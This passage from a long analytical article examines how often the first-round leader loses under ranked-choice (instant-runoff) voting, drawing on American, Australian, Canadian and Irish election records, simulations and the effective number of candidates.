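In Alaska's 2026 US House race, Nick Begich, the Republican incumbent, led Bill Hill, an independent, by 5.8 points in first choices and won the final round by 51.35% to 48.65%. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang 2026), another FairVote article, reports that 57% of voters who ranked a minor or write-in candidate first also ranked someone else. The minor candidates together had only 10.8% of first choices, so at most about 6.2% of the original ballots could transfer to Hill or Begich, and Hill needed nearly all of them to win. Voters who ranked the Democrat, Eric Hafner, first went to Hill by 45% to 6%, but those who ranked the Libertarian, Jim McDermott, first went to him by only 34% to 29%.

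First choices alone decided the other two main statewide races. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, won the governorship with 51.0%, and Peltola won the Senate seat with just over 50%.

The clearest new come-from-behind win in November was probably in Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes most of Portland. Preliminary results in *Ranked choice voting delivers better city elections* (Hutchinson 2026) show that Serena Cruz led the seven-candidate race for the District 2 commission seat until the fifth round. Officials then eliminated Nathan Ong Norris, whose supporters strongly preferred Bri Williams to Cruz, and Williams took the lead. Several progressive groups had endorsed both Williams and Ong Norris, so the two seem to have split the vote as the two Democrats did in Pierce County in 2008.

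Shannon Singleton led the race for county chair throughout and was ahead by 56.2% to 43.8% in the final round. In Boulder, Colorado, Mayor Aaron Brockett started with 48.6% to Aquiles La Grave's 25.5% and passed 50% after only two eliminations. La Grave would have needed nearly all the other candidates' ballots to overtake Brockett.

FairVote does not say whether its July total of 32 includes Maine's June primaries. If it doesn't, adding Shah, Baldacci and Cruz would bring the total to 35, or 7% of 500 contests, and counting the year's other races in the denominator would lower that share. Several prominent leaders lost in 2026, but their losses have little effect on an average that covers two decades of results.

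### What the record leaves out

The American record covers a small and unusual part of the country. Only 10 cities used IRV or its multi-winner form in 2016, according to *A big night for ranked choice voting* (Sumpter, 2026). FairVote, which Sumpter leads, now expects the number to pass 50 cities, counties and states, with over 17 million people, or about one American in twenty. The results from before Maine adopted IRV therefore come almost entirely from local elections, and a few cities with many council districts account for a large share of the contests.

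Many of these cities also have one dominant party. Griffiths (2026), in *DC's First Ranked Choice Election Just Exposed How Many Votes*, calls Washington "a one-party town". The Democratic primary there can be crowded and close, while the nominee wins the general election easily. If a city uses IRV for both, each cycle adds general elections that are almost certain to end in a first-round majority. Using IRV only for primaries, as New York does, keeps those general elections out of the count of IRV elections.

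It is hard to know what this means for places where both parties can win. Lockwood expects more come-from-behind wins in national politics, and notes that in five of the eight presidential elections from 1992 to 2020, third-party and independent votes exceeded the winner's margin in the states that decided the result. But transfers would have changed the winner only if enough of those voters preferred the runner-up, and the Libertarian's voters in Alaska split almost evenly.

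Lockwood counts eight federal general-election contests in Maine in 2018 and 2020, with one come-from-behind win, by Jared Golden over Bruce Poliquin in the 2nd District in 2018. That is 12.5%, but the sample is small, and the next such win could easily have been several elections away. Even a low rate can matter, since Golden's win changed which party held one of Maine's two House seats.

### Does repeal hide come-from-behind wins?

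A come-from-behind win can make voters doubt the method that produced it. Joseph Cerrone and Cynthia McClintock tested this with a survey experiment in *Ranked-Choice Voting, Runoff, and Democracy* (2021). According to FairVote, respondents reacted negatively to the idea of a come-from-behind win under IRV, but were not dissatisfied with one in a two-round runoff or with a plurality winner who lacked a majority. IRV and two-round runoffs are similar, but perhaps a second election makes the change in leader easier to see and accept.

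FairVote replies that places often adopt IRV because of dissatisfaction with plurality winners. Both claims can be true, since voters may dislike a plurality winner with 35% of the vote and also dislike seeing the first-round leader lose.

Some places have dropped IRV soon after a first-round leader lost. Pierce County's voters repealed it in 2009, the year after Pat McCarthy overtook Shawn Bunney. Burlington, Vermont, repealed it in 2010, the year after its mayor won from behind. But San Francisco still uses IRV 16 years after Cohen's victory, and Maine kept it after Golden's. Oberstaedt and Buskey (2026), in *Alaska approves ranked choice voting for third time in a row*, report that Alaskans narrowly rejected repeal in 2024 and rejected it again in 2026, by 54% to 46%. Opposition to IRV does not require a famous come-from-behind win, since Alaska had repeal campaigns even though Peltola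 had led on first choices in 2022.

Repeal doesn't necessarily bias the national rate. If leaders were equally likely to lose everywhere, repealing instant-runoff voting after a leader lost would shorten some places' records but not change the expected national rate. The places that repealed would have unusually high rates but few elections, and combining their elections with those from everywhere else would offset the high rates.

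The bias appears when leaders are more likely to lose in some places than in others. Suppose two hypothetical towns each plan to hold 50 IRV contests, and the leader has a 2% chance of losing each contest in the first town and a 10% chance in the second. If both towns keep IRV, the average rate is 6%. If each instead repeals IRV after its first come-from-behind win, the first town would hold about 32 IRV contests on average and the second about 10. Across many such pairs, the combined rate would fall to about 3.9%, because the towns where leaders lose more often would hold fewer IRV contests.

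This example exaggerates the effect, since most places with a come-from-behind win have not repealed IRV. Differences in which places adopt IRV may bias the record in the opposite direction. If places with crowded, divided elections are more likely to adopt it, the record will contain more contests in which transfers can change the winner than a random sample of American elections would. In Washington, D.C., for example, Anita Bonds won the 2022 at-large primary with 36% of the vote, and voters approved IRV two years later.

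## How often the leader has lost in Australia and other countries

Australia has the longest national record of IRV elections, having used the system for every House of Representatives election since its parliament adopted it in 1918. In 2013, 2016 and 2025, the first-round leader lost in about 10% of seats, compared with about 6% of American contests with three or more candidates. The two rates can be roughly compared because Australian seats usually have many candidates, with an average of 7.5 in 2025.

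### The federal record since 1963

The ACE Project, an online encyclopaedia of elections, gives figures for every federal election from 1963 to 1996. Lists on the website AustralianPolitics.com cover four later elections. The 2025 figures come from Ben Raue's *The House of Representatives results*, a chapter in *Landslide* (Sawer, Sheppard and Warhurst, 2026).

| Election | Seats that needed preferences | Leader lost, all seats | Leader lost, seats that needed preferences |
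|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 19.2% | 6.6% | 34% |
| 1966 | 25.0% | 4.0% | 16% |
| 1969 | 32.0% | 9.6% | 30% |
| 1972 | 39.2% | 11.2% | 29% |
| 1974 | 26.0% | 7.9% | 30% |
| 1975 | 18.9% | 5.5% | 29% |
| 1977 | 36.2% | 3.1% | 9% |
| 1980 | 32.0% | 4.8% | 15% |
| 1983 | 24.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1984 | 29.7% | 8.8% | 30% |
| 1987 | 36.5% | 2.7% | 7% |
| 1990 | 60.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| 1993 | 42.2% | 8.2% | 19% |
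| 1996 | 39.2% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 1998 | 66.9% (99 of 148) | 4.7% (7) | 7% |
| 2001 | 58.0% (87 of 150) | 4.0% (6) | 7% |
| 2013 | 64.7% (97 of 150) | 10.0% (15) | 15% |
| 2016 | 68.0% (102 of 150) | 10.7% (16) | 16% |
| 2025 | 92.7% (139 of 150) | 10.0% (15) | 11% |

Raue's count agrees with the older figures. He finds that four of the 21 elections before 2013 had more than ten come-from-behind wins, with a peak of 14 in 1972. Multiplying the ACE percentages by the size of the House also gives four such elections, with 12 wins in 1969, 14 in 1972, 13 in 1984 and 12 in 1993. The elections of 2004, 2007 and 2010, which the table omits, must therefore have had ten or fewer each. Raue describes the number as steady over the five elections from 2013 to 2025.

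The ACE percentage implies that 58 seats needed preferences in 1996, while *1996 Primary Vote Winners, Preference Vote Losers* (1996) gives 65. Both sources give seven seats where the leader lost.

Leaders in Australia now lose more seats than they used to because far more seats need preferences, but a leader without a majority is less likely to lose. From 1963 to 1975, about 27% of seats needed preferences, and the leader lost more than a quarter of those. In 2025, nearly every seat needed them, and the leader lost about one in nine, close to the American rate of 9%.

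The likely reason is that when nearly everyone voted for one of two major parties, a leader fell short of half the first-round vote only if the rival was close behind. With 47% for the leader, 45% for the rival and 8% for a minor candidate, the rival needs more than 62.5% of the transfers to win. Now that a third of voters vote for other candidates, safe seats go to preferences too. A leader with 45% against a rival's 25% loses only if the rival gets more than 83% of the remaining 30%.

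### The 2025 election

In 2025, candidates won first-round majorities in 11 Australian seats, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Seats decided on first preferences* (2025). Labor, the main centre-left party, won eight of them, and the Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties, won three. First-round leaders won 124 of the other 139 seats and lost 15.

Raue's breakdown of those 15 makes it possible to work out how many seats each party led on first choices:

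| Party | Seats won | Won from behind | Led but lost | Seats led on first choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 94 | 9 | 1 | 86 |
| Coalition | 43 | 0 | 13 | 56 |
| Independents | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Greens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Others | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A plurality count of the same first choices would still have given Labor a comfortable majority in the 150-seat House. The Coalition would have had 13 more members, and half the independents would have lost.

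Bradfield, in Sydney, was the closest of these contests. With 93.6% of votes counted, The Nightly, a news site, reported that the Liberal candidate, Gisele Kapterian, had 38.1% of first choices and the independent, Nicolette Boele, had 27.0%. Boele won by a margin that rounds to zero. In Melbourne, the leader of the Greens, Adam Bandt, led on first choices but lost to Labor. In Fowler, Labor led on first choices but lost to Dai Le, the sitting independent.

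In Ryan, a Brisbane seat, the Coalition's Maggie Forrest led on first choices but lost to the Greens' Elizabeth Watson-Brown, who won 53.3% of the final count. With three candidates left, Watson-Brown had been 0.78 points ahead of Labor's Rebecca Hack, who was eliminated. Hack would also have beaten Forrest, with 57.8%.

In Fisher and Grey, by contrast, the Coalition may have won because of the order of elimination. Independents narrowly missed the final two in both, and the Coalition then beat Labor. Raue estimates from transfers elsewhere that the independents might have won if they had reached the final two.

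### Full ranking and predictable transfers

Federal voters must number every candidate, so almost no ballots are exhausted. A 1990 count in Richmond, New South Wales, shows how much this can matter. Charles Blunt, the leader of the National Party, had 40.9% of first choices, and Labor's Neville Newell had 26.7%. In the ACE Project's table, Blunt was 9,540 votes ahead of Newell when three candidates were left. The other remaining candidate, anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, had 18,903 votes.

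Newell needed 75.6% of the ballots transferred from Caldicott, got 77.4%, and won by 684 votes. Only 275 of Caldicott's ballots were exhausted. If more than about 8% had been, and the rest had split the same way, Blunt would have kept the seat. In Pierce County, about a quarter of Goings's ballots were exhausted at the same stage.

Transfers also follow party lines closely enough to predict which leaders are at risk of losing. In 2022 the Coalition led Labor by 35.7% to 32.6% in national first choices. The Tally Room, Raue's website, reports that 85.7% of Greens voters ranked Labor above the Coalition. The Coalition received much smaller shares of preferences from the two largest parties of the populist right, with 64.3% from One Nation and 61.9% from the United Australia Party.

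These preference flows more than offset the Coalition's lead. The Greens won 12.25% of first choices, and their voters' preferences gave Labor a net gain of about 8.7 percentage points. One Nation and United Australia voters together made up 9.1%, but theirs gave the Coalition a net gain of only about 2.4 points. Labor had 52.1% when the commission counted every ballot as a choice between Labor and the Coalition.

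Parties try to steer these flows with how-to-vote cards, leaflets that suggest a number for every candidate on the ballot. A voter who cares about one or two candidates may still have to rank seven or eight, and can copy the card to do so. The ACE Project reports that 75% of voters surveyed at two state by-elections in 1992 followed their party's directions.

However, the cards probably change few winners. Bonham (2021), an Australian election analyst, calls their effect on outcomes minor and thinks their main use is to prevent invalid votes. Beaumont (2025), in *Preference deals can decide the outcome of a seat in an election*, says that only the major parties' voters follow the cards in significant numbers. The count usually never reaches those voters' lower choices, because their candidates are in the final pair. A major party's card can matter a great deal when its candidate comes third,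 and many independents win this way.

### From Coalition splits to Labor's advantage

Australia adopted IRV because conservative parties were splitting their vote. In the Swan by-election of 1918, the last federal contest under plurality, the Nationalists and the new Country Party divided the conservative vote and Labor won, according to the Parliament of Australia. The Corangamite by-election that December was the first under IRV. Labor's James Scullin, a future prime minister, led on first choices but lost to a candidate from the Victorian Farmers' Union.

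Similar reversals still happened 80 years later in seats where the Liberals and Nationals both stood. In Parkes in 1998, Labor's Barry Brebner led the National candidate, Tony Lawler, by 35.6% to 28.4% on first choices, but Lawler won with 54.1% after preferences, according to *primary vote leads overturned on preferences 1998* (1998). In Cowper in 2001, Labor's Jenny Bonfield led the National candidate, Luke Hartsuyker, by 32.3% to 29.9%, but Liberal transfers helped him win with 54.7%, according to *primary leads overturned on preferences* (2001).

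The Coalition also benefited from the Democratic Labor Party, a breakaway from Labor whose voters mostly ranked the Coalition above Labor. The ACE Project concludes that if first choices alone had decided each seat, the Coalition would have lost the 1961 and 1969 elections, and Labor would have lost in 1990. The first-choice leader lost in about 10% of seats in 1969 and only 6% in 1990. Even a low rate of reversals can change the government when they mostly favour one side and the parliament is closely divided.

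The advantage from preferences shifted to Labor at the 1990 election, which it won with less than 40% of first choices. Labor openly campaigned for the second or third preferences of people voting for the Greens and the Australian Democrats, a centrist party, and offered policy concessions on the environment. It received about two thirds of their preferences. Since then Labor has regularly won seats where it trailed on first choices, while the Coalition has not won one that way since 2001.

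In 2013, the candidate who led on first choices lost after preferences were counted in 15 seats, according to *2013 primary vote winners preference vote losers* (2013). All 15 were Coalition candidates, and 12 of them lost to Labor. In 2016, the leader lost in 16 seats, and 15 of those leaders were from the Coalition. Labor won 14 of these 15 seats, and the Nick Xenophon Team, a minor party, won Mayo. In the remaining seat, Batman, Labor overtook the Greens. The Coalition won the 2016 election with 76 seats, although it had led on first choices in 91.

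Most of the first-choice leaders who lost in 2016 had small leads. *2016 primary vote winners preference vote losers* (2016) gives both candidates' first-choice shares in 15 of the 16 seats, and the median lead was 3.3 points. The exception was Melbourne Ports, where Labor's Michael Danby trailed the Liberal candidate by 27.0% to 41.9% on first choices but won with 51.4% after preferences. None of the losing leaders had more than 42.3% of first choices.

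### Independents and minor parties

*Preferences Help Non-Majors Beat Major Parties Far More Than The Other Way* (Bonham, 2025) lists 89 Australian federal, state and territory contests since 1990 in which a candidate from outside the major parties overtook a major-party candidate who led on first preferences. The list omits the Nick Xenophon Team's victory in Mayo, so the true count is at least 90. The reverse happened in only ten contests, and Bonham considers four of those unusual, mainly because a major party was absent or the Coalition ran two candidates. He compiled the list to test a claim by some supporters of small right-wing parties that preferences protect the major parties.

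The Coalition lost 69 of the 89 seats and Labor lost 20. Independents do well because each major party's voters tend to prefer them to the other major party, and so can help them defeat its candidate. A minor candidate whom both sides dislike doesn't get this help. In Blair in 1998, Pauline Hanson, the founder of One Nation, led the first count with 36.0%, but Labor's preferences helped the Liberal candidate, Cameron Thompson, win after starting with 21.7%.

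These contests have become more common as the major parties have declined. The parties' combined share of first choices fell from 74.8% in 2019 to 66.4% in 2025. The average winner's share fell from more than 50% in 2007 to 42% in 2022, according to *Not your parents electoral system* (Raue, 2023). The final pair was something other than Labor and the Coalition in 27 seats in 2022 and 35 in 2025.

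The growth of these parties has changed who overtakes the leader more than how often it happens. In 2016, only one of the 16 candidates who won from behind came from outside the major parties. Nine did in 2022, and six of the 15 did in 2025.

Winning from third place is still rare. The Tally Room's *Understanding 3CP trends* compares the first count with the last three candidates in all 151 seats in 2022. The final pair differed from the top two in the first count in only four seats. One was Brisbane, where Stephen Bates of the Greens started third, narrowly behind Labor, and won. In Groom, the independent Suzie Holt reached the final pair from fourth place but lost.

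More such upsets are likely if the gap between second and third place keeps shrinking. With three candidates left, that gap averaged more than 25 percentage points in 2007 and about 15 in 2022 and 2025. It was below one point in eight seats in 2025, twice as many as in 2022.

### Western Canada

Three Canadian provinces have used IRV. Alberta used it in rural districts from 1926 to 1955, Manitoba used it outside Winnipeg from 1927 to 1953, and British Columbia used it in its 1952 and 1953 elections. Harold Jansen studied all three provinces in *The Political Consequences of the Alternative Vote* (2004) and concluded that in practice the system differed little from plurality.

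British Columbia is the famous exception. The Liberals and Conservatives governed the province together and introduced IRV partly to keep out the Co-operative Commonwealth Federation (CCF), a socialist party, expecting their supporters to rank each other's candidates. But in 1952 many voters, including CCF supporters, gave lower choices to Social Credit, a party that had never held a seat in the province.

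The CCF won about 31% of first choices across the province to Social Credit's 27%, but Social Credit won 19 of the 48 seats and the CCF won 18. The Liberals won six and the Conservatives four. Social Credit formed a minority government, won a majority in 1953, and then restored plurality voting.

The province's result depended on an unusual four-way contest. Transfers were much less likely to change the winner where one party dominated, as Social Credit did in Alberta after 1935.

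### Ireland

Ireland elects its president by IRV, and voters may rank as few candidates as they like. Between 1945 and 2025, nine presidential elections had more than one candidate, and three of those had only two. Of the six with three or more candidates, two ended in first-round majorities, for Michael D. Higgins in 2018 and Catherine Connolly in 2025. The other four needed transfers, and the first-round leader won in 1945, 1997 and 2011 and lost in 1990.

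In Ireland's 1990 presidential election, Brian Lenihan of Fianna Fáil, then the largest party, led with 694,484 first-choice votes. Mary Robinson, whom the Labour Party had nominated, had 612,265, and Austin Currie of Fine Gael had 267,902. After Currie was eliminated, 205,565 of his ballots went to Robinson and 36,789 to Lenihan, while 25,548 were exhausted. Robinson needed 67% of the transferred ballots to overcome Lenihan's 82,219-vote lead. She got 85% and won the election.

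Fewer than 10% of Currie's ballots were exhausted, even though voters did not have to rank a second candidate. Fine Gael and Labour had often governed together against Fianna Fáil, so most of Currie's voters had a clear second choice.

Ireland normally elects several members of parliament from each district, but a by-election for one vacant seat uses IRV. In Dublin South-West in 2014, Cathal King of Sinn Féin led on first choices but lost to Paul Murphy of the Anti-Austerity Alliance. In the four by-elections of November 2019, every first-round leader won.

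One loss in nine presidential elections is 11%, and one in four is 25%. These are too few elections to reliably estimate how often the leader loses in Ireland.

### Compulsory and optional ranking

Ranking rules also differ between Australian states, which allows a comparison between places with similar parties. New South Wales made ranking optional for state elections in 1981. Queensland did so in 1992 but returned to compulsory ranking in 2016. Victoria and South Australia require voters to rank every candidate, according to the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters' *Voting systems*.

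Many voters rank only one candidate when the law allows it. The ACE Project reports that 43% and 63% did so at the two New South Wales by-elections in 1992, and 23% at Queensland's general election that year. The Queensland rate was higher where a major party's how-to-vote card listed only one choice. Labor voters were more likely than Coalition voters to rank only one candidate.

The results from 2016 allow a rough estimate of how many federal leaders would survive if ballots could exhaust. Under full ranking, a winner from behind gains enough from transfers to cover the original lead and the final margin. If a share *e* of the other candidates' ballots is exhausted and the rest split as before, the gain shrinks by the same share. The leader then survives if

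*e* > final margin / (original lead + final margin)

In Longman, for example, Labor was 3.63 points behind on first choices but finished 1.58 points ahead. The first-choice leader would have won if more than about 30% of the other candidates' ballots had been exhausted. Across the 15 seats with complete figures, three leaders would have won if 25% of those ballots had been exhausted, in Herbert, Hindmarsh and Melbourne Ports. Two more would have won at 50%, in Longman and Griffith. The other ten would still have lost.

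By this estimate, compulsory ranking accounts for less than half of Australian reversals. The estimate is crude because voters who stop ranking early may have weaker preferences than those who continue, or different ones, and their party may change its advice when the ranking rule changes.

Compulsory ranking also removes some ballots before the count starts. Officials reject a federal House ballot that ranks only one of several candidates, though the same ballot is valid at a New South Wales state election. Invalid ballots of all kinds made up 5.6% of House ballots nationally at the 2025 federal election, including 8.1% of those in New South Wales and 4.2% in Victoria. The Australian totals therefore leave out some voters whose ballots would be exhausted in America.

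Bonham's list is a partial check on the estimate. Candidates from outside the major parties overtook a major-party leader in 13 of about 850 seats at New South Wales general elections from 1991 to 2023, or 1.5%. At federal general elections from 1990 to 2022, they did so in 19 of about 1,790, or 1.1%, counting Mayo. Optional ranking does not prevent such wins. The list leaves out contests where Labor and the Coalition overtook each other, which made up most of the federal reversals in 2013 and 2016.

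Queensland is a better test because it changed its ranking rule while keeping many of the same parties. Under optional ranking, non-major candidates overtook major-party leaders in 12 of 801 seats (1.5%) at nine general elections. Since the return to compulsory ranking, they have done so in 5 of 279 (1.8%).

Eight of the 12 cases under optional ranking came in 1998, when One Nation first stood and won six seats after trailing Labor on first preferences. Excluding that election, the rate under optional ranking is 0.6%, about a third of the later rate. One new party had a larger effect on Queensland's figures than the change in the ranking rule, and the five cases since 2017 are too few to separate the two effects.

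## How the number of candidates changes the answer

With two candidates, plurality and IRV always elect the same person. With three, they can disagree, and in simulations with random rankings, disagreement becomes more common with each additional candidate. The effect seems much weaker in real elections, mainly because few candidates on a long ballot attract many votes.

### Why a larger field could unseat the leader

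Adding a third candidate can make plurality and IRV pick different winners. Suppose 55% of voters prefer B to A. If only A and B run, B wins under both rules. If C then enters with views close to B's and takes 15 points of B's support, A leads B by 45% to 40% and wins under plurality. Under IRV, C is eliminated and those ballots transfer to B, who still wins with 55%.

More candidates also tend to mean a smaller share for the leader. In the model that Tomlinson and colleagues used to study moderation, with voters and candidates spread evenly along a line, the plurality winner's share with many candidates is close to

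(ln *m* + ln ln *m*) / (2*m*)

where *m* is the number of candidates plus one. This gives about 7.5% of the vote with 30 candidates and 3% with 100. A leader with 7.5% has hardly any head start, since more than 90% of the ballots belong to somebody else.

This makes it easier to overtake the leader, as the transfer formula shows. If three candidates have 45%, 35% and 20% of first choices, the second needs 75% of the transfers. If new candidates then take half of each candidate's voters, the leader's margin falls from 10 points to 5, while the ballots available to transfer rise from 20% of the total to 60%. The second candidate then needs only about 54% of them.

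But the second candidate may not get that 54%. If the new candidates' voters all rank their old favourites second, transferring their ballots restores the original 45%, 35% and 20%, and the second candidate still needs 75% of the third candidate's ballots. Adding candidates lowers agreement only when they draw votes unevenly, as C did from B, or when their voters' lower choices favour one of the finalists.

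A larger field also allows more orders of elimination. Three candidates can finish in six orders and six candidates in 720. The 13 named candidates in New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary could have finished in about 6.2 billion orders (Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson, *Simpler Than You Think*, 2026).

The order in which candidates are eliminated can decide the winner, as it did in a 2021 Minneapolis council race with five candidates. McCune and Wilson report that after the two weakest candidates were eliminated, Yusra Arab had 3,236 votes, Robin Worlobah 2,879 and Cam Gordon 2,800. Gordon was eliminated next, and Worlobah gained enough of his votes to beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. If Gordon had finished ahead of Worlobah, who led him by only 79 votes, Arab would have faced Gordon and, according to the ballot rankings, would have won.

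Most of the possible elimination orders never come close to happening. In New York's count, Kathryn Garcia was the only candidate to overtake another on the way to the final two, passing Maya Wiley for second place. Deshpande and colleagues also measured how many extra ballots each losing candidate would have needed to win. Among candidates reasonably close to winning, the order of elimination matched the ranking by this measure in 104 of 106 single-winner contests in New York and Alaska.

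### What simulations predict

The impartial culture model, in which each voter picks a ranking at random, shows how far agreement could fall if no candidate had an advantage. Under this model, the rate at which a two-round runoff and plurality pick the same winner can be calculated for any number of candidates, *n*.

With *V* voters, the gaps between candidates' first-choice totals behave as if each total varied independently, with a standard deviation of √(*V*/*n*). The leader's margin over the second candidate is therefore *G*√(*V*/*n*), where *G* is the gap between the two largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. The voters who put neither finalist first make up (*n* − 2)/*n* of the electorate. They split at random, and their net effect on the margin has a standard deviation of √(*V*(*n* − 2)/*n*). Dividing the margin by this standard deviation removes *V*, and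 the chance that the leader loses is the average value of

Φ(−*G*/√(*n* − 2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With three candidates this gives the 24.5% found earlier. As *n* grows, the leader's margin becomes small compared with the effect of the other voters, and the chance of losing approaches one half.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (Dickerson, Martin and McCune, 2023) cites simulations by Kilgour, Grégoire and Foley that compare IRV winners on full ballots with IRV winners on ballots cut to two rankings. With random rankings, the winners differed in about 20% of elections with four candidates, 30% with five and 40% with six. Plurality counts only the first ranking, so its winner should differ from the full-ballot IRV winner even more often.

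*Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2022) extended such simulations to 40 candidates. With random rankings, shorter ballots were less likely to produce the same winner as IRV with full rankings. Even ballots with three rankings did so less than half the time once there were 12 candidates.

| Candidates | Plurality and a two-round runoff agree | Plurality and IRV agree |
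|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| 4 | 68% | less than 80% |
| 5 | 64% | less than 70% |
| 6 | 62% | less than 60% |
| 10 | 57% | – |
| 12 | – | less than 50% |

The runoff column comes from the formula above. With four or more candidates, IRV probably agrees with plurality less often than a runoff does, because under IRV the first-round leader can be eliminated before the final round as well as lose in it.

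When voters and candidates were spread evenly along a line, ballots limited to three rankings produced the same winner as full IRV less than half the time once there were nine or more candidates. With random rankings, it took more candidates for agreement to fall below half. In very large fields in the line model, about a third of plurality winners come from outside the exclusion zone and almost no IRV winners do, so plurality and IRV must disagree at least about a third of the time.

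Agreement survives much better when voters share similar views about the candidates. The *Mallows model* starts from one central ranking and scatters voters' rankings around it. A parameter, φ, runs from 0, where everyone has the same ranking, to 1, where rankings are random. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) applies this model to a top-two runoff with four candidates. When voters may rank only one candidate, the runoff winner is simply the first-choice leader, so these results also measure agreement between plurality and a runoff:

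| φ | 100 voters | 200 voters | 300 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 65% | 63% |

The last row again uses impartial culture. Its figures are a little below the 68% for a large electorate, probably because ties are common with so few voters. In the other rows, agreement rises with the number of voters because voters' random differences increasingly cancel out, leaving the shared ranking.

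With 300 voters, moving from random rankings (impartial culture) to φ = 0.8 raises how often the two methods pick the same winner from 63% to 94%. Going from three candidates to ten under impartial culture lowers it by less than 20 percentage points. A simulated rate for a given number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to real elections unless the simulated voters agree with one another about as much as real voters do.

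### What happens in real elections

Plurality and IRV agree far more often in real elections with many candidates than they do with random rankings. Dickerson and colleagues compared the two methods' winners in 1,171 sets of ballots, leaving out elections with a first-round majority. The methods picked the same winner in 76.1% of these contests, which typically had seven candidates. Under impartial culture, the random-ranking model, agreement is already below 60% with six candidates.

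Most of these ballots come from Scottish council wards that elect several members, and the study recounted them as if each ward had only one seat. IRV and plurality probably disagree more often in these recounts than in ordinary IRV elections, because a party that hopes to win two seats may run two strong candidates, who then split its first-choice votes. Dickerson and colleagues also expect such recounts to produce unusually close results.

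In this collection, agreement between plurality and IRV doesn't seem to fall steeply as the number of candidates rises. Of the 218 contests with six candidates, 153 (70%) had the same winner however many rankings were counted, so plurality and IRV agreed. The same was true of 75% of all the other contests, even though about three quarters of those had seven or more candidates. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

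American data are too thin to give reliable rates by number of candidates. FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, gives its 6% rate of come-from-behind wins for all contests with three or more candidates together. The American political contests that Dickerson and colleagues collected show how small the separate groups can be:

| Candidates | American contests without a first-round majority | Leader losses expected at a 9% rate |
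|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 31 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 6 or more | 14 | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that leaders in every group lose at FairVote's rate for contests that go past the first round. One extra loss in the five-candidate group would add almost eight percentage points to its rate. Detecting a rise from 9% to 18% with reasonable confidence would take more than 200 contests in each group, but only about 300 to 355 contests in the whole country have gone past the first round.

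Australian House seats usually have more candidates than American contests, but leaders without a first-round majority lost at about the same rate there in 2025.

Long ballots make so little difference partly because many of the candidates have no chance of winning. In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) say they know of no single-winner IRV election with five or more viable candidates. A typical fifth candidate is very weak and is eliminated first, so the contest then behaves like one with three or four candidates. In the five-candidate Minneapolis race, for example, the outcome depended on the last three candidates.

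### Counting the candidates who matter

Political scientists often use the *effective number of candidates* to allow for weak candidates. It is one divided by the sum of the squared vote shares:

*N* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

Here *p*₁ is the first candidate's share of first choices, *p*₂ the second's, and so on. If five candidates have 20% each, *N* is 5. If two candidates have 55% and 40%, and five others have 1% each, *N* is only about 2.2, because squaring makes the small shares negligible.

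The ballot in New York's 2021 mayoral primary listed 13 names, but the effective number of candidates was about 5.0. Eric Adams had 30.7% of first choices, Maya Wiley 21.4%, Kathryn Garcia 19.6% and Andrew Yang 12.2%, and the squares of these shares add up to 0.193. The nine other named candidates and the write-ins had 16.1% between them but add only about 0.005, for a total of 0.1985. The effective number is one divided by this total.

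The effective number, *N*, also limits the leader's share to between 1/*N* and 1/√*N*. The sum of the squared shares equals 1/*N*. This sum cannot exceed the leader's share, because no candidate has a larger share, and it cannot be less than the square of the leader's share, which is part of the sum. In New York, the limits were about 20% and 45%.

If *N* is below two, the leader must have a first-round majority, so plurality and IRV must pick the same winner. If *N* is four or more, no candidate can have a majority. Between two and four, whether the leader has one depends on how the votes are divided. For example, *N* is three when three candidates have equal shares, and almost exactly three when one candidate has 54% and five others have 9.2% each. Any of the three equal candidates could win, but the candidate with 54% wins under both rules.

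| Election | Named candidates | Effective number | Leader's first choices | Leader's result under IRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York mayor, Democratic primary, 2017 | 5 | 1.8 | 72% | Certain to win |
| Irish president, 1990 | 3 | 2.7 | 44% | Lost |
| Berkeley council, District 8, 2014 | 4 | 3.9 | 29% | Won by 16 votes |
| New York mayor, Democratic primary, 2021 | 13 | 5.0 | 31% | Won by 7,197 votes |

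The 2017 primary used plurality, and its figures come from the returns that Deshpande and colleagues reproduce. Bill de Blasio won 72% of the votes for named candidates, so he would also have won any IRV count of the same first choices. The primary had more candidates than the 1990 Irish election, but only the Irish election's first-choice leader was at risk of losing under IRV.

Berkeley's four candidates were almost equally strong. Lori Droste led with 1,318 first choices, ahead of George Beier with 1,198, Mike Cohen with 1,165 and Jacquelyn McCormick with 837. Droste stayed ahead throughout and beat Beier 2,072 to 2,056.

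When the effective number of candidates (*N*) is high, transfers have more room to change the result, but *N* cannot be used to predict which candidate they will favor. Ireland's election had a smaller *N* than Berkeley's, but Brian Lenihan still lost because 85% of the transferred ballots went to Mary Robinson. *N* also overstates how many candidates can win. New York's *N* of five includes Yang, who trailed Adams by 18 points and, before he was eliminated, gained fewer votes from transfers than Adams did.

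#### Open seats

The two New York primaries also differ in that de Blasio was the incumbent in 2017, while the office was open in 2021. Open seats tend to have more candidates and weaker front-runners, so anyone who simply compared large fields with small ones would attribute part of the effect of an open seat to the number of candidates.

Removing candidates from the ballot would not undo this. If New York had limited its 2021 primary to the four strongest candidates, Adams would still have faced three serious rivals for an open office. Adding eight unknown candidates to the 2017 race would have made the ballot as long as the one in 2021, but de Blasio, the incumbent, would almost certainly still have won a majority. The fairest comparison would match contests on the leader's share and on whether an incumbent was running, then vary the number of candidates, but there have been too few American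 contests to do this.

### Long ballots and short rankings

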